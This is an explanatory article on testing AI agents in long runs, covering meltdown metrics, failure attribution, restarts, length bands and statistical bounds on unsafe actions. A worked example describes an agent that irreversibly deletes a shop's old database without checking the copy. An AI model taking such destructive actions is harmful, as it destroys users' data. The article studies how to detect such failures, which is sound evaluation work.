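A program can also look for signs in the trajectory that an agent has lost its way. Khanal and colleagues propose one called the meltdown onset point, based on how varied the agent's tool use is. For the last five tool calls, let *pᵢ* be the share that used tool *i*. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

If the agent used five different tools once each, each share is one fifth and *H* = ln 5, or 1.61. If it used one tool five times, *H* = 0. The meltdown begins at the first step where *H* is above a threshold and has risen by more than a set amount over the previous five steps. Khanal and colleagues settled on a threshold of 1.711 and counted any rise, however small.

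That threshold is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2. Five different tools in five calls give an *H* of 2.32 bits, four give 1.92, and three give at most 1.52. Comparing the threshold with 1.61, the value for five tools in natural logarithms, would wrongly suggest that the alarm could never go off. In practice, the alarm goes off when the agent has used at least four different tools in its last five calls.

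On the shop's run, this measure gives a false alarm and then misses the real problem. Suppose that up to step 21 the agent uses only two tools, one for database commands and one for reading files. At step 22 it lists a folder, at step 23 it reads the report template, and at step 24 it fetches exchange rates. The last five calls then include four tools, so the alarm goes off at step 24, even though the agent is working sensibly. From step 35 on, the last five calls are all the same search, so *H* is zero. The measure can't detect a tight loop on one tool, which is about as clear a breakdown as an agent can have.

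Khanal and colleagues report the most meltdowns in two of the best models they tested. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. They suggest that capable models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, and describe such an agent as calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes. But repeated calls to the same tool would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that better agents use more tools. The paper's table of the measure's precision and recall is empty, so it is not yet known how often its alarms are right.

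Repetition is easier to detect directly. Khanal and colleagues' harness has a separate check that stops a run if the agent makes the same call, with the same arguments, at least three times in six steps. It would stop the shop's run at step 33. It would also stop a programming agent that runs the tests three times with one edit between runs, which is normal in debugging. A better check would count only calls that return the same result as before with no change to the environment in between. Comparing results also catches an agent that varies its search slightly each time and keeps finding nothing.

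Even a good repetition check finds step 33, which is 27 steps after the error. The check can save money by ending a hopeless run, but it doesn't explain the failure.

### Labels from people

Wang and colleagues sort the failures in HORIZON into seven categories, and regard the last three as mainly a problem of long tasks.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | Something outside the agent changes or breaks, or the agent fails to notice a change |
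| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it |
| False assumption | The agent relies on something it hasn't checked |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong subtasks or does them in the wrong order |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an earlier rule or fact that is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | The agent repeats or builds on its own earlier mistakes |
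| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in the context |

The shop's run fits at least three of these categories. Treating archived orders as duplicates was a false assumption, deleting the old database before checking the copy was a planning error, and the sales report was based on an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues accept that categories can overlap, but they give each failed run only one label in their published results.

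Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 23% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.61 means the experts agreed on about 70% of the runs. A language model used as a judge had a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a second expert, because it may have matched one person's habits, and with 40 runs both figures are quite uncertain.

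The judge then labelled 1,995 failed runs. Planning errors were the most common category for both models tested, while history error accumulation accounted for only about one run. This is surprising, since much other evidence suggests that agents often build on their own mistakes. The labelling rule may explain the low count. In their worked examples, Wang and colleagues chose the cause nearest to the run's turning point, and a judge that does the same will rarely choose a category about earlier steps.

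They define the turning point as the first irreversible divergence or the start of a loop, which on the shop's run would be step 21. But in one of their own examples, a web agent first leaves the page it needs at step 4, repeats the mistake many times, and runs out of steps. The failure is marked at step 61, where the harness stopped the agent.

Fan and colleagues instead label every step in a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, 8,509 steps in total. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Two people labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have influenced them. However, other people who relabelled 100 trajectories without these suggestions agreed with the original labels 84% of the time.

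After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the shop's run, step 6 and nearly every step after it would count as wrong, leaving about 8 of the 40 steps (20%) correct.

Now imagine a weaker agent that makes the same wrong export and gives up at step 7. Five of its seven steps are correct, which is 71%, though it did less of the job. Fan and colleagues found this effect in real data. The smallest model they used to produce trajectories, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because on hard tasks it tended to stop before it could make more mistakes. The share of correct steps is therefore a poor way to compare agents whose runs differ in length. (Stopping at step 7 would also have left the old database intact, but the 71% doesn't measure that either.)

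The first step marked −1 is less affected by run length, but it may not have caused the failure. In Fan and colleagues' data, 4% to 14% of steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark, so agents evidently recover from some errors.

### How accurately models find the step

Experts can't read thousands of long trajectories, so several groups have tried to automate the search for the step where a run went wrong. The usual measure is step accuracy, the share of failed runs for which a method picks the same step that people chose. Papers on multi-agent systems often also report agent accuracy, the share for which the method picks the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is coarser, because one agent may act many times in a run. Agent accuracy is useless for a single-agent system, since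 the answer is always the same.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning did best of 20 models on Fan and colleagues' trajectories. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of trajectories, counting error-free runs, where it only had to report no error. The trajectories are also short, averaging between eight and nine labelled steps.

In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on sets of runs of different lengths, without giving any method the correct answer to the task. The table shows step accuracy for some of these methods.

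| Method | Model | Mean of 9 turns | Mean of 29 turns | Mean of 52 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole trajectory | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Judge goes through it step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| ErrorProbe, which adds a second check | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 28.3% | 21.8% |
| SOAP, the paper's own method | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 23.2% | 34.5% |
| SOAP | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.5% | 30.4% | 28.7% |

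Every method does worse on both longer sets than on the short one, and even the best is wrong about two thirds of the time at 52 turns. However, a random guess would be right more than 10% of the time on the short set and probably only a few per cent on the longest, so SOAP's 34.5% may be the more impressive result. The sets also come from different systems and tasks, which makes them harder to compare. The longest has only 58 trajectories, half of them used for testing, so one more correct answer adds over three points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

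Repeated halving fails when a model has to judge which half of a run contains the error. GPT-4o, asked to pick the half, then the quarter, and so on, found the right step in only 4.6% of the longest runs. Halving needs a reliable check at each stage, such as a program that tests whether all the orders still exist. A model can easily choose the wrong half, and the rest of the search then excludes the step where the error occurred.

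Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain why judges tend to pick a step after the actual error. Later steps inherit the error and produce failed calls, contradictions and retries, which look much worse than the original mistake. In the shop's run, the ten identical searches are much easier to notice than the one missing category of orders at step 6.

SOAP tries to correct for this. It runs a small model over the trajectory and uses the model's internal activations to give each step a suspicion score *S*. It then estimates from the model's attention how strongly each later step depends on each earlier one, and calculates

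new score of step *i* = *S*(*i*) + γ*B*(*i*),

where *B*(*i*) is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step *i*, and γ sets how much this counts. If the failed searches at steps 31 to 40 depend heavily on the export, step 6 becomes more suspicious. With Qwen3.5-9B, this correction raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short set, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the longest. It did least where one would expect late symptoms to be the biggest problem, though 29 test trajectories are too few to say why.

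*LongRCA Bench* provides much more data, with 1,140 human-labelled failed trajectories. All six methods it tested scored lower there than on Who&When, the source of the shortest and longest sets in the table, even when an answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct. The paper notes that the two benchmarks also cover different domains, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

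Another way to counter late answers is to make the judge keep searching. The prompts in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) require a judge to go over the trajectory several times and open every part it hasn't read. It may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only with an exact quotation as evidence. On the shop's run, a judge that first chose step 30 could move to step 21 and then to step 6. But a judge that has gone back too far can't correct itself.

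For now, a tester should treat a model's answer about where a long run went wrong as a suggestion. Asking the model for the five most likely steps is probably more useful than asking for one, provided the tester has a way to test them.

### Restarting from a saved step

*DeFA* (2026) has a language model judge whether correcting a step, and continuing from there, would have turned failure into success. In the paper's example, one agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting wrong count. The method picks out step 16, as did the people who labelled the run. The model's judgement is untested, but if the harness saved the state at each step, the tester can check it by correcting step 16 and restarting the run from that point.

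Suppose the shop's tester makes 20 restarts from each of several points, with these invented results.

| Starting point | Successful restarts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| After step 5 | 16 |
| After step 6 | 9 |
| After step 6, with a complete export file | 17 |
| After step 20 | 7 |
| After step 21 | 0 |

The wrong export lowers the success rate from 80% to 45%, and repairing the export restores it. The deletion then removes any remaining chance of success. Both steps contributed to the failure, and the table shows roughly how much each one lowered the success rate. Small differences, such as between 16 and 17, could easily be random variation.

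The restarts without a repair are essential because they show that the original run was partly bad luck. The agent noticed and fixed the gap by itself in 9 of those 20 restarts. If the tester had seen only the 17 successful restarts with a complete file, the export would have looked like the whole explanation. If the unrepaired restarts had also succeeded 17 times, the export would not have been the cause.

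The repair should change as little as possible. The tester has to replace both the export file and the record of step 6 in the agent's context, or the agent will read that it left out the archived orders. A message such as "you forgot the archived orders" would repair the error but also give the agent a hint, which might make it more careful later on. Each restart should get only as many steps as remained in the original run, because extra steps alone could lead to success.

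Files and databases are easy to restore for a restart, but an email that has reached a customer can't be unsent, so outside services have to be simulated. The 100 restarts in the table could also take up to 2,840 steps, compared with 40 in the original run. It therefore makes sense to narrow down the candidate steps first with state checks and a judge, and to restart only from those.

Khanal and colleagues suggest restarting during a run, though they did not test this. When the meltdown alarm goes off, the harness would save the work and continue from the last verified point with an empty context. In the shop's run this would not help, because the alarm comes at step 24, when the old database is already gone.

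Restarting just before the critical moment is a quick way to measure how often the agent takes an unsafe action there. If the agent deleted the old database without comparing the two databases in all 13 of the failed restarts from step 20, it does so about 65% of the time in that situation. The tester can stop each restart as soon as the agent either deletes the old database or compares the two, which may take only a step or two.

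## Planning tests across short, typical and long runs

A tester with a limited budget has to decide how many runs of each length to make. Long before AI agents existed, programmers faced a simpler version of this choice when they tested loops.

### What loop testing offers

A loop repeats a block of code, for instance once for each employee on a payroll. TU Delft's *Loop Boundary Criteria* notes that testing every possible number of repetitions can be infeasible. Programmers therefore test a few numbers at which mistakes are likely. NC State's *Testing*, a programming course page, lists seven from a 2005 textbook by Pressman. For a loop that should repeat up to *n* times, the tester runs it zero times, once, twice, some number of times in between, *n* − 1 times, *n* times and *n* + 1 times. The middle case represents all the ordinary ones, while the extreme cases catch errors such as a program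 that crashes when there are no employees or skips the last one.

An agent's loop can have the same tests, with the step limit as the maximum. The table assumes a limit of 100 steps.

| Loop test | Test for an agent | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero times | A question that needs no tool | A user asks what deleting a table would do, and the agent deletes it |
| Once | One tool call, then an answer | The agent ignores the result and guesses |
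| Twice | A second call that depends on the first | The agent looks up a customer number, then uses a different one |
| A typical number | An ordinary job | Any failure common in daily use |
| One below the limit | A job that ends at step 99 | The harness stops the run too early |
| At the limit | A job that ends at step 100 | The harness records a finished job as a cut-off run |
| One above the limit | A job that needs step 101 | The run stops halfway through a change |

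Suppose an agent is moving 50 boxes of stock between two warehouses in a database. It subtracts them from one warehouse at step 100 and would add them to the other at step 101. If the harness stops the run between these steps without cleaning up, 50 boxes disappear from the records. A test of a clean stop therefore checks that no change is half made, that no process is still running, and that the user is told the job is unfinished. A script can replace the model in this test, requesting a fixed series of tool calls so that the run lasts exactly 99, 100 or 101 steps, at almost no cost.

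The comparison with ordinary loops has limits. A program usually does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so one test at each number of passes is enough, but an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Testers also can't set how many steps an agent takes. They can only choose tasks by the number of steps required and record how many the agent takes. Finally, an agent's context grows during a run, whereas a loop executes the same code on every pass, so testing an agent at one middle length can't represent all the other lengths.

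### How long deployed agents run

Most requests to coding agents are short, and a few are very long. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. A session is a whole conversation, and a request is one user instruction plus everything the agent does before handing back control.

| Tool calls | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
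|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Per session | 101.4 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |

At least a quarter of requests used no tool, so the "zero times" test covers a common case. The median request took 2 steps, the 90th percentile was about 21 and the 99th about 87. A few very long sessions made the average session four times as long as the median, so the average alone is a poor basis for a test plan. The records come from the researchers' own daily work, so other users' requests may differ.

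Larger datasets give similar averages per request. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 9 calls per prompt, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found an average of around 10 actions per prompt, and sometimes over 100, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Prompts from users who seemed expert at the task led to about 12 actions, and those from novices to about 5, so the same agent may do longer runs at a company whose users are more expert.

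Agents that work in the background seem to run longer. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected logs from agents on GitHub that take a task and work alone in a fresh environment until they propose a code change. These runs averaged 45.6 tool calls, about four times Zhu and colleagues' average per request. Richards and colleagues call each run a session, although other researchers would call it a turn or a request. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, use "session" for a whole conversation. They recorded 761 million model calls in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, or nearly 60 per session. Richards and colleagues report that the same study covered 95.1 million turns, or only about 8 calls per turn.

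Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025. That threshold rose to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover interactive use, so they probably miss many of the longest unattended runs. They also mostly describe programming, which accounts for only about half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public API.

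### Turning logs into length bands

OpenAI advises matching the length of real runs, which requires knowing how long the agent's real runs are. The operator's own logs are the best source for this. Percentiles are convenient boundaries between short, typical and long runs. Zhu and colleagues' figures would give the following bands.

| Band | Steps per request | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1–2 | about 50% |
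| Typical | 3–21 | about 40% |
| Long | 22–87 | about 9% |
| Very long | 88 or more | about 1% |

When sampling from the logs, the tester should draw whole runs rather than individual tool calls. A random sample of tool calls overrepresents long runs, as Anthropic warns about its own data. If each step makes one call, a 200-step run contributes 100 times as many calls to the logs as a 2-step run.

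Finding where a run starts can also be difficult. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote only 30.8% of the messages labelled as coming from the user in logs from OpenClaw, another agent. The harness generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled prompts. Counting each of these as a new request would split long runs into short pieces. Users also end some runs early. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns, and we can't tell from the logs how long those runs would have lasted.

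A short request may come late in a long session. In half of the steps in Zhu and colleagues' data, the model read more than about 119,000 tokens of earlier context. Long sessions contribute most of the steps, so this figure doesn't describe a typical session, but a two-step test in a fresh session still leaves out a common situation. The harness had to compact the context at least once in about 10% of sessions.

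For nested loops, where one loop runs inside another, NC State recommends testing the inner loop first, with the outer loop at its minimum, and then testing the outer loop while the inner one runs a typical number of times. Testers can treat a session the same way, with the steps within a request as the inner loop and the requests as the outer one. They would first try requests of every length in fresh sessions, then sessions with many requests of typical length, including some sessions that continue past a compaction.

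The bands should also contain a similar mix of work. *Trace2Eval* (2026) selected 129 test tasks to match a sample of real coding requests in their mix of task type, situation, technical field and user role. Run length was not one of its categories, but a tester could add it so that, for example, the long band isn't mostly database work while the short band is questions about code.

### Estimating an average and finding rare failures

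A random sample of real requests is best for estimating how often an agent succeeds in ordinary use. A sample of 770 requests would take about 6,800 steps at Zhu and colleagues' average of 8.8 steps per request. If the agent succeeded in 92.5% of the requests, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

But only about eight of those requests would be very long. Even if none of the eight led to an unsafe action, the true rate of unsafe actions in very long runs could still be as high as 31%. A tester looking for late failures needs far more long runs than a random sample contains.

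The same tests can serve both purposes if the tester corrects for the extra long runs. If *w* is a band's share of real requests and *s* is its success rate, then

average success in use = Σ *w* × *s*, added over all bands.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 98% of short runs, 92% of typical ones, 70% of long ones and 40% of very long ones. Weighted by the shares in the table above, its average success rate is 92.5%. If the tester made 200, 300, 150 and 120 runs in the four bands and pooled them, the pooled success rate would be 81%.

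The average also hides problems in the rarest band. If success in very long runs fell from 40% to zero, the average would drop by only 0.4 points. Reporting each band separately makes such a drop visible.

Some tests for rare failures don't belong in the average. A tester may choose situations that provoke unsafe actions, such as jobs that can't be completed within the rules. These tests can reveal a problem quickly, but their failure rate is a poor guide to how often the agent fails in ordinary work unless the tester knows how often such situations arise.

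### An experiment with equal bands

Khanal and colleagues gave each length band the same number of tasks, which is better for comparing lengths than for estimating average use. They had 33 tasks for each combination of the four bands and three kinds of work, or 396 in total. All ten models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, and 23,392 of the 23,760 planned runs were completed. The table shows the average partial credit in the simpler harness.

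| Human time | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Every band has the same mix of work, so the differences between bands can't come from a change in that mix. The design also shows that a single overall curve would be misleading, because only the software scores fell steeply. Most of that fall came between the two shortest bands, and a test of only very short and very long tasks could not have shown where it happened.

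A budget may have contributed to the decline in software. The harness limited each run to 120,000 input tokens. If that counts everything sent to the model, a run with the token figures in the shop example would hit the limit after 13 steps, whereas successful runs of the longer software tasks typically take 15 to 25. Some runs lasted more than 30 steps, so their contexts must have grown more slowly, but the limit was tight enough that the share of cut-off runs in each band matters. (The paper also gives the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another.)

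The second harness added a notepad that the agent could write to and then saw at every step. No model scored higher with the notepad on the two longer bands, and several scored lower. This is another reason to test the harness that people will use.

The order of tests also matters. In Khanal and colleagues' trial run, three models on free accounts hit their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order would prevent this, because an interruption would then remove runs of every length.

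### Succeeding every time

Many operators give an agent the same job repeatedly, such as checking stock every night. For them, the important figure may be pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of a task. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success on task *i* and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = the average of *pᵢ*^k over all tasks.

Raising the average success rate to the power *k* usually gives a much lower figure than the actual rate of *k* successes in *k* runs (pass^k). On customer-service tasks in the benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs, and Khanal and colleagues cite 25% for eight successes in eight runs. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives only 2%. One would expect this difference if some tasks are much easier than others. For example, if the agent always succeeds at a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance at the rest, its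 average success rate is 61% and its pass^8 is about 25%.

A tester who has made *n* runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded, can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Averaging these estimates over the tasks in a band gives the band's pass^k. The notation is easy to confuse with pass@k, which usually means at least one success in *k* runs.

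Khanal and colleagues also propose measuring whether results become more variable on long tasks by dividing the variance of success in the two longer bands by the variance in the two shorter ones. The four strongest models had ratios of about 2.4 to 2.6, and the other six had ratios of 1.26 or less. They conclude that a high ratio is a sign of capability, and advise operators to prefer models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high ratio.

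But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. This is largest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 100%, so the success rates alone predict most of the ratio.

| Model | Success, shorter bands | Success, longer bands | Ratio predicted from *p*(1 − *p*) | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
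| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

MiniMax has a high ratio because it almost always succeeds on short tasks but succeeds less often on long ones. A new version that succeeded in 94% of runs at every length would clearly be better, but its ratio would fall to about 1. Preferring models with a high ratio would therefore favor the current version over the better one.

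The ratio also can't show whether an agent is inconsistent, because Khanal and colleagues calculate the variance across tasks. An agent that always passes the same 83% of long tasks and always fails the rest is consistent, but its results still vary widely from task to task. A more direct measure of inconsistency is the share of tasks in each band that the agent passes on some runs and fails on others.

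### A plan for 40,000 steps

Suppose a tester can run up to 40,000 steps in total and mainly wants to find unsafe actions. One reasonable plan is to do runs near the median length, in the middle of the typical band, near the top of the long band, and well into the very long band.

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps | Share of steps | Upper bound if no run is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 1% | 1.5% |
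| 12 | 300 | 3,600 | 9% | 1% |
| 80 | 150 | 12,000 | 30% | 2% |
| About 200 | 120 | 24,000 | 60% | 2.5% |

The last column gives the highest rate of unsafe runs that is still consistent with seeing none, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all safe is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 120 runs, the bound is 3/120, or 2.5%. One unsafe run among the 120 would raise it to about 4%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the four is wrong could be almost 19%. Replacing the 3 with about 4.4 gives 95% confidence in all four together, but raises the bound for the longest runs to 3.7%.

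The longest runs take 60% of the steps but have the weakest bound. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 safe runs, or 60,000 steps. Even if the tester used the whole step budget for 200 of these 200-step runs and all were safe, the bound would only fall to 1.5%. The money may also run out sooner than expected from the step count. With the shop example's token figures and no compaction, the longest runs would account for 82% of all tokens read.

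Short runs take so few steps that it often makes sense to add more. Another 400 two-step runs would take 800 steps, as many as four of the longest runs, and would lower the bound for short runs from 1.5% to 0.5%. Because short runs are about half of all requests, this would do more to bound the overall number of unsafe requests than any other use of 800 steps, but it wouldn't reveal failures that happen late in a run.

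If the tester assumes that unsafe actions are equally likely at every step, 40,000 safe steps give an upper bound of 3/40,000 per step, or about 1.5% for a 200-step run. This is lower than the 2.5% bound from the longest runs alone, but unlike that bound, it depends on an assumption that would be false if unsafe actions were more likely late in a run. Neither method gives a reliable bound for runs of 2,000 steps, and no other calculation from this plan does either.

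The agent chooses how many steps to take, so the totals will differ from the plan. A small trial run in each band would show how large the difference is. The tester should also keep some steps in reserve, since finding the cause of an unsafe action in a long run usually requires restarts.

### Why repeated runs don't replace varied tasks

Building 6 long tasks and running each 20 times would take less work than building 120 tasks. Both give 120 runs, but the 2.5% bound applies only to the 120 separate tasks.

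Suppose an agent acts unsafely whenever it finds a file that another program has locked, and 2% of real jobs contain such a file. A test of 120 different jobs has a 91% chance of including at least one locked file. With 6 jobs, the chance is 11%, and repeating those jobs doesn't raise it.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same result. With *m* runs of each task, *N* runs are worth about

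*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, 20 runs of each of 6 tasks are worth about 11 independent runs. If none of the 120 is unsafe, the upper bound is then about 23%. A high correlation is realistic for task success, given how often repeated runs in METR's data had the same result. It may be lower for unsafe actions that happen mostly by chance.

Khanal and colleagues' pilot study had 19 tasks, only one or two of which were very long software tasks. The average partial credit on these was 0.68, compared with 0.44 in the main study, which had 33 such tasks. The pilot included more than 1,300 runs, but these couldn't make up for having so few tasks. The two stages tested partly different models, which may explain some of the gap in scores.

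Testers still need repeated runs to measure pass^k and to check whether a failure was bad luck. A tester with 120 long runs could run 60 tasks once and another 20 tasks three times each. That covers 80 different tasks and gives some evidence of consistency.

### Cheaper substitutes for long runs

Starting from a prepared history uses far fewer tokens than a complete long run. The tester loads a record of, for example, 150 steps into the agent's context, restores the matching files and databases, and lets the agent continue for 10 steps. With the shop example's token figures, those 10 steps read about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 13.2 million for a complete 160-step run. This is a sixteenth of the steps but about an eighth of the tokens, because each of the 10 steps reads the long history.

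If the agent takes no unsafe actions when continuing 300 different histories, the rate of unsafe actions over steps 151 to 160 is probably below 1%. But that estimate doesn't cover earlier or later steps. A 10-step continuation would also miss a violation that takes an hour of attempts, like the one at OpenAI.

The history may be unrealistic. If a person or another model wrote it, it won't contain the mistakes that the tested agent would have made and then repeated. Using the agent's own recorded runs is better, but choosing only tidy, successful runs leaves out the confused ones. Zhu and colleagues note that both Claude Code and Codex encrypt the model's reasoning in their logs, so a history rebuilt from even a complete log may lack that reasoning.

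A tester can also lower the context size that triggers compaction in the harness, so that compaction happens at step 20 instead of step 150. This quickly shows whether an important instruction survives compaction. It won't reproduce the difficulty of summarising 150 steps of work, so an agent that passes may still lose instructions in a real long run.

Breaking a long job into short ones and testing those separately is less useful, because the whole job succeeds only if every part does. Khanal and colleagues suggest that dividing long tasks in this way could raise an agent's success rate towards its rate on short tasks, but that would be true only of each part. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 92.9% of runs on the shortest tasks. At that rate, it would complete a job with four such parts only about 74% of the time, compared with the 79.8% it achieved on very long tasks. Checking each part and repeating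 it after a failure could help, but the benefit would come from the checks rather than from dividing the job.

Testers still need some complete long runs, whichever of these methods they use. They can compare how often the agent fails at steps 151 to 160 of complete runs with how often it fails at the same steps after a prepared history. If the rates are similar, testers can use prepared histories for most of the remaining tests of that part of the run. With 120 complete runs, the comparison will detect only large differences.

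### What to report for each band

A single success rate for the whole suite depends on how many runs the tester chose for each length band. Readers therefore need separate results for each band, with enough detail to reweight them for their own use. The table shows an invented example for the long band.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 150 tasks from the operator's logs, one run each |
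| Length | 60 to 100 required steps; the agent took a median of 78 steps, with a 90th percentile of 124 |
| Setup | The model, harness and tools; compaction at 150,000 tokens; a limit of 160 steps |
| Outcomes | 105 runs succeeded, 33 failed and 12 hit the limit |
| Success rate | 70% with the limit, and between 70% and 78% without it |
| Unsafe runs | None in 150, with an upper bound of 2% for runs of up to 160 steps |
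| Technical faults | 2 of 152 planned runs ended because of a fault outside the agent |
| Share of real use | 9% of requests |

Testers should report technical faults on a separate line because these faults may affect long runs more than short ones. Khanal and colleagues recommend reporting how many planned runs finished without a technical fault. If testers repeated any tasks, they should report pass^k with the value of *k* and the number of tasks. They should also count runs that started from prepared histories separately from complete runs.

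The 2% bound on unsafe runs covers only what happened before the limit. Counting all 12 cut-off runs as unsafe would put the share at 8%. The report should also give the length of the longest completed run, because the tests contain no direct evidence about longer runs.
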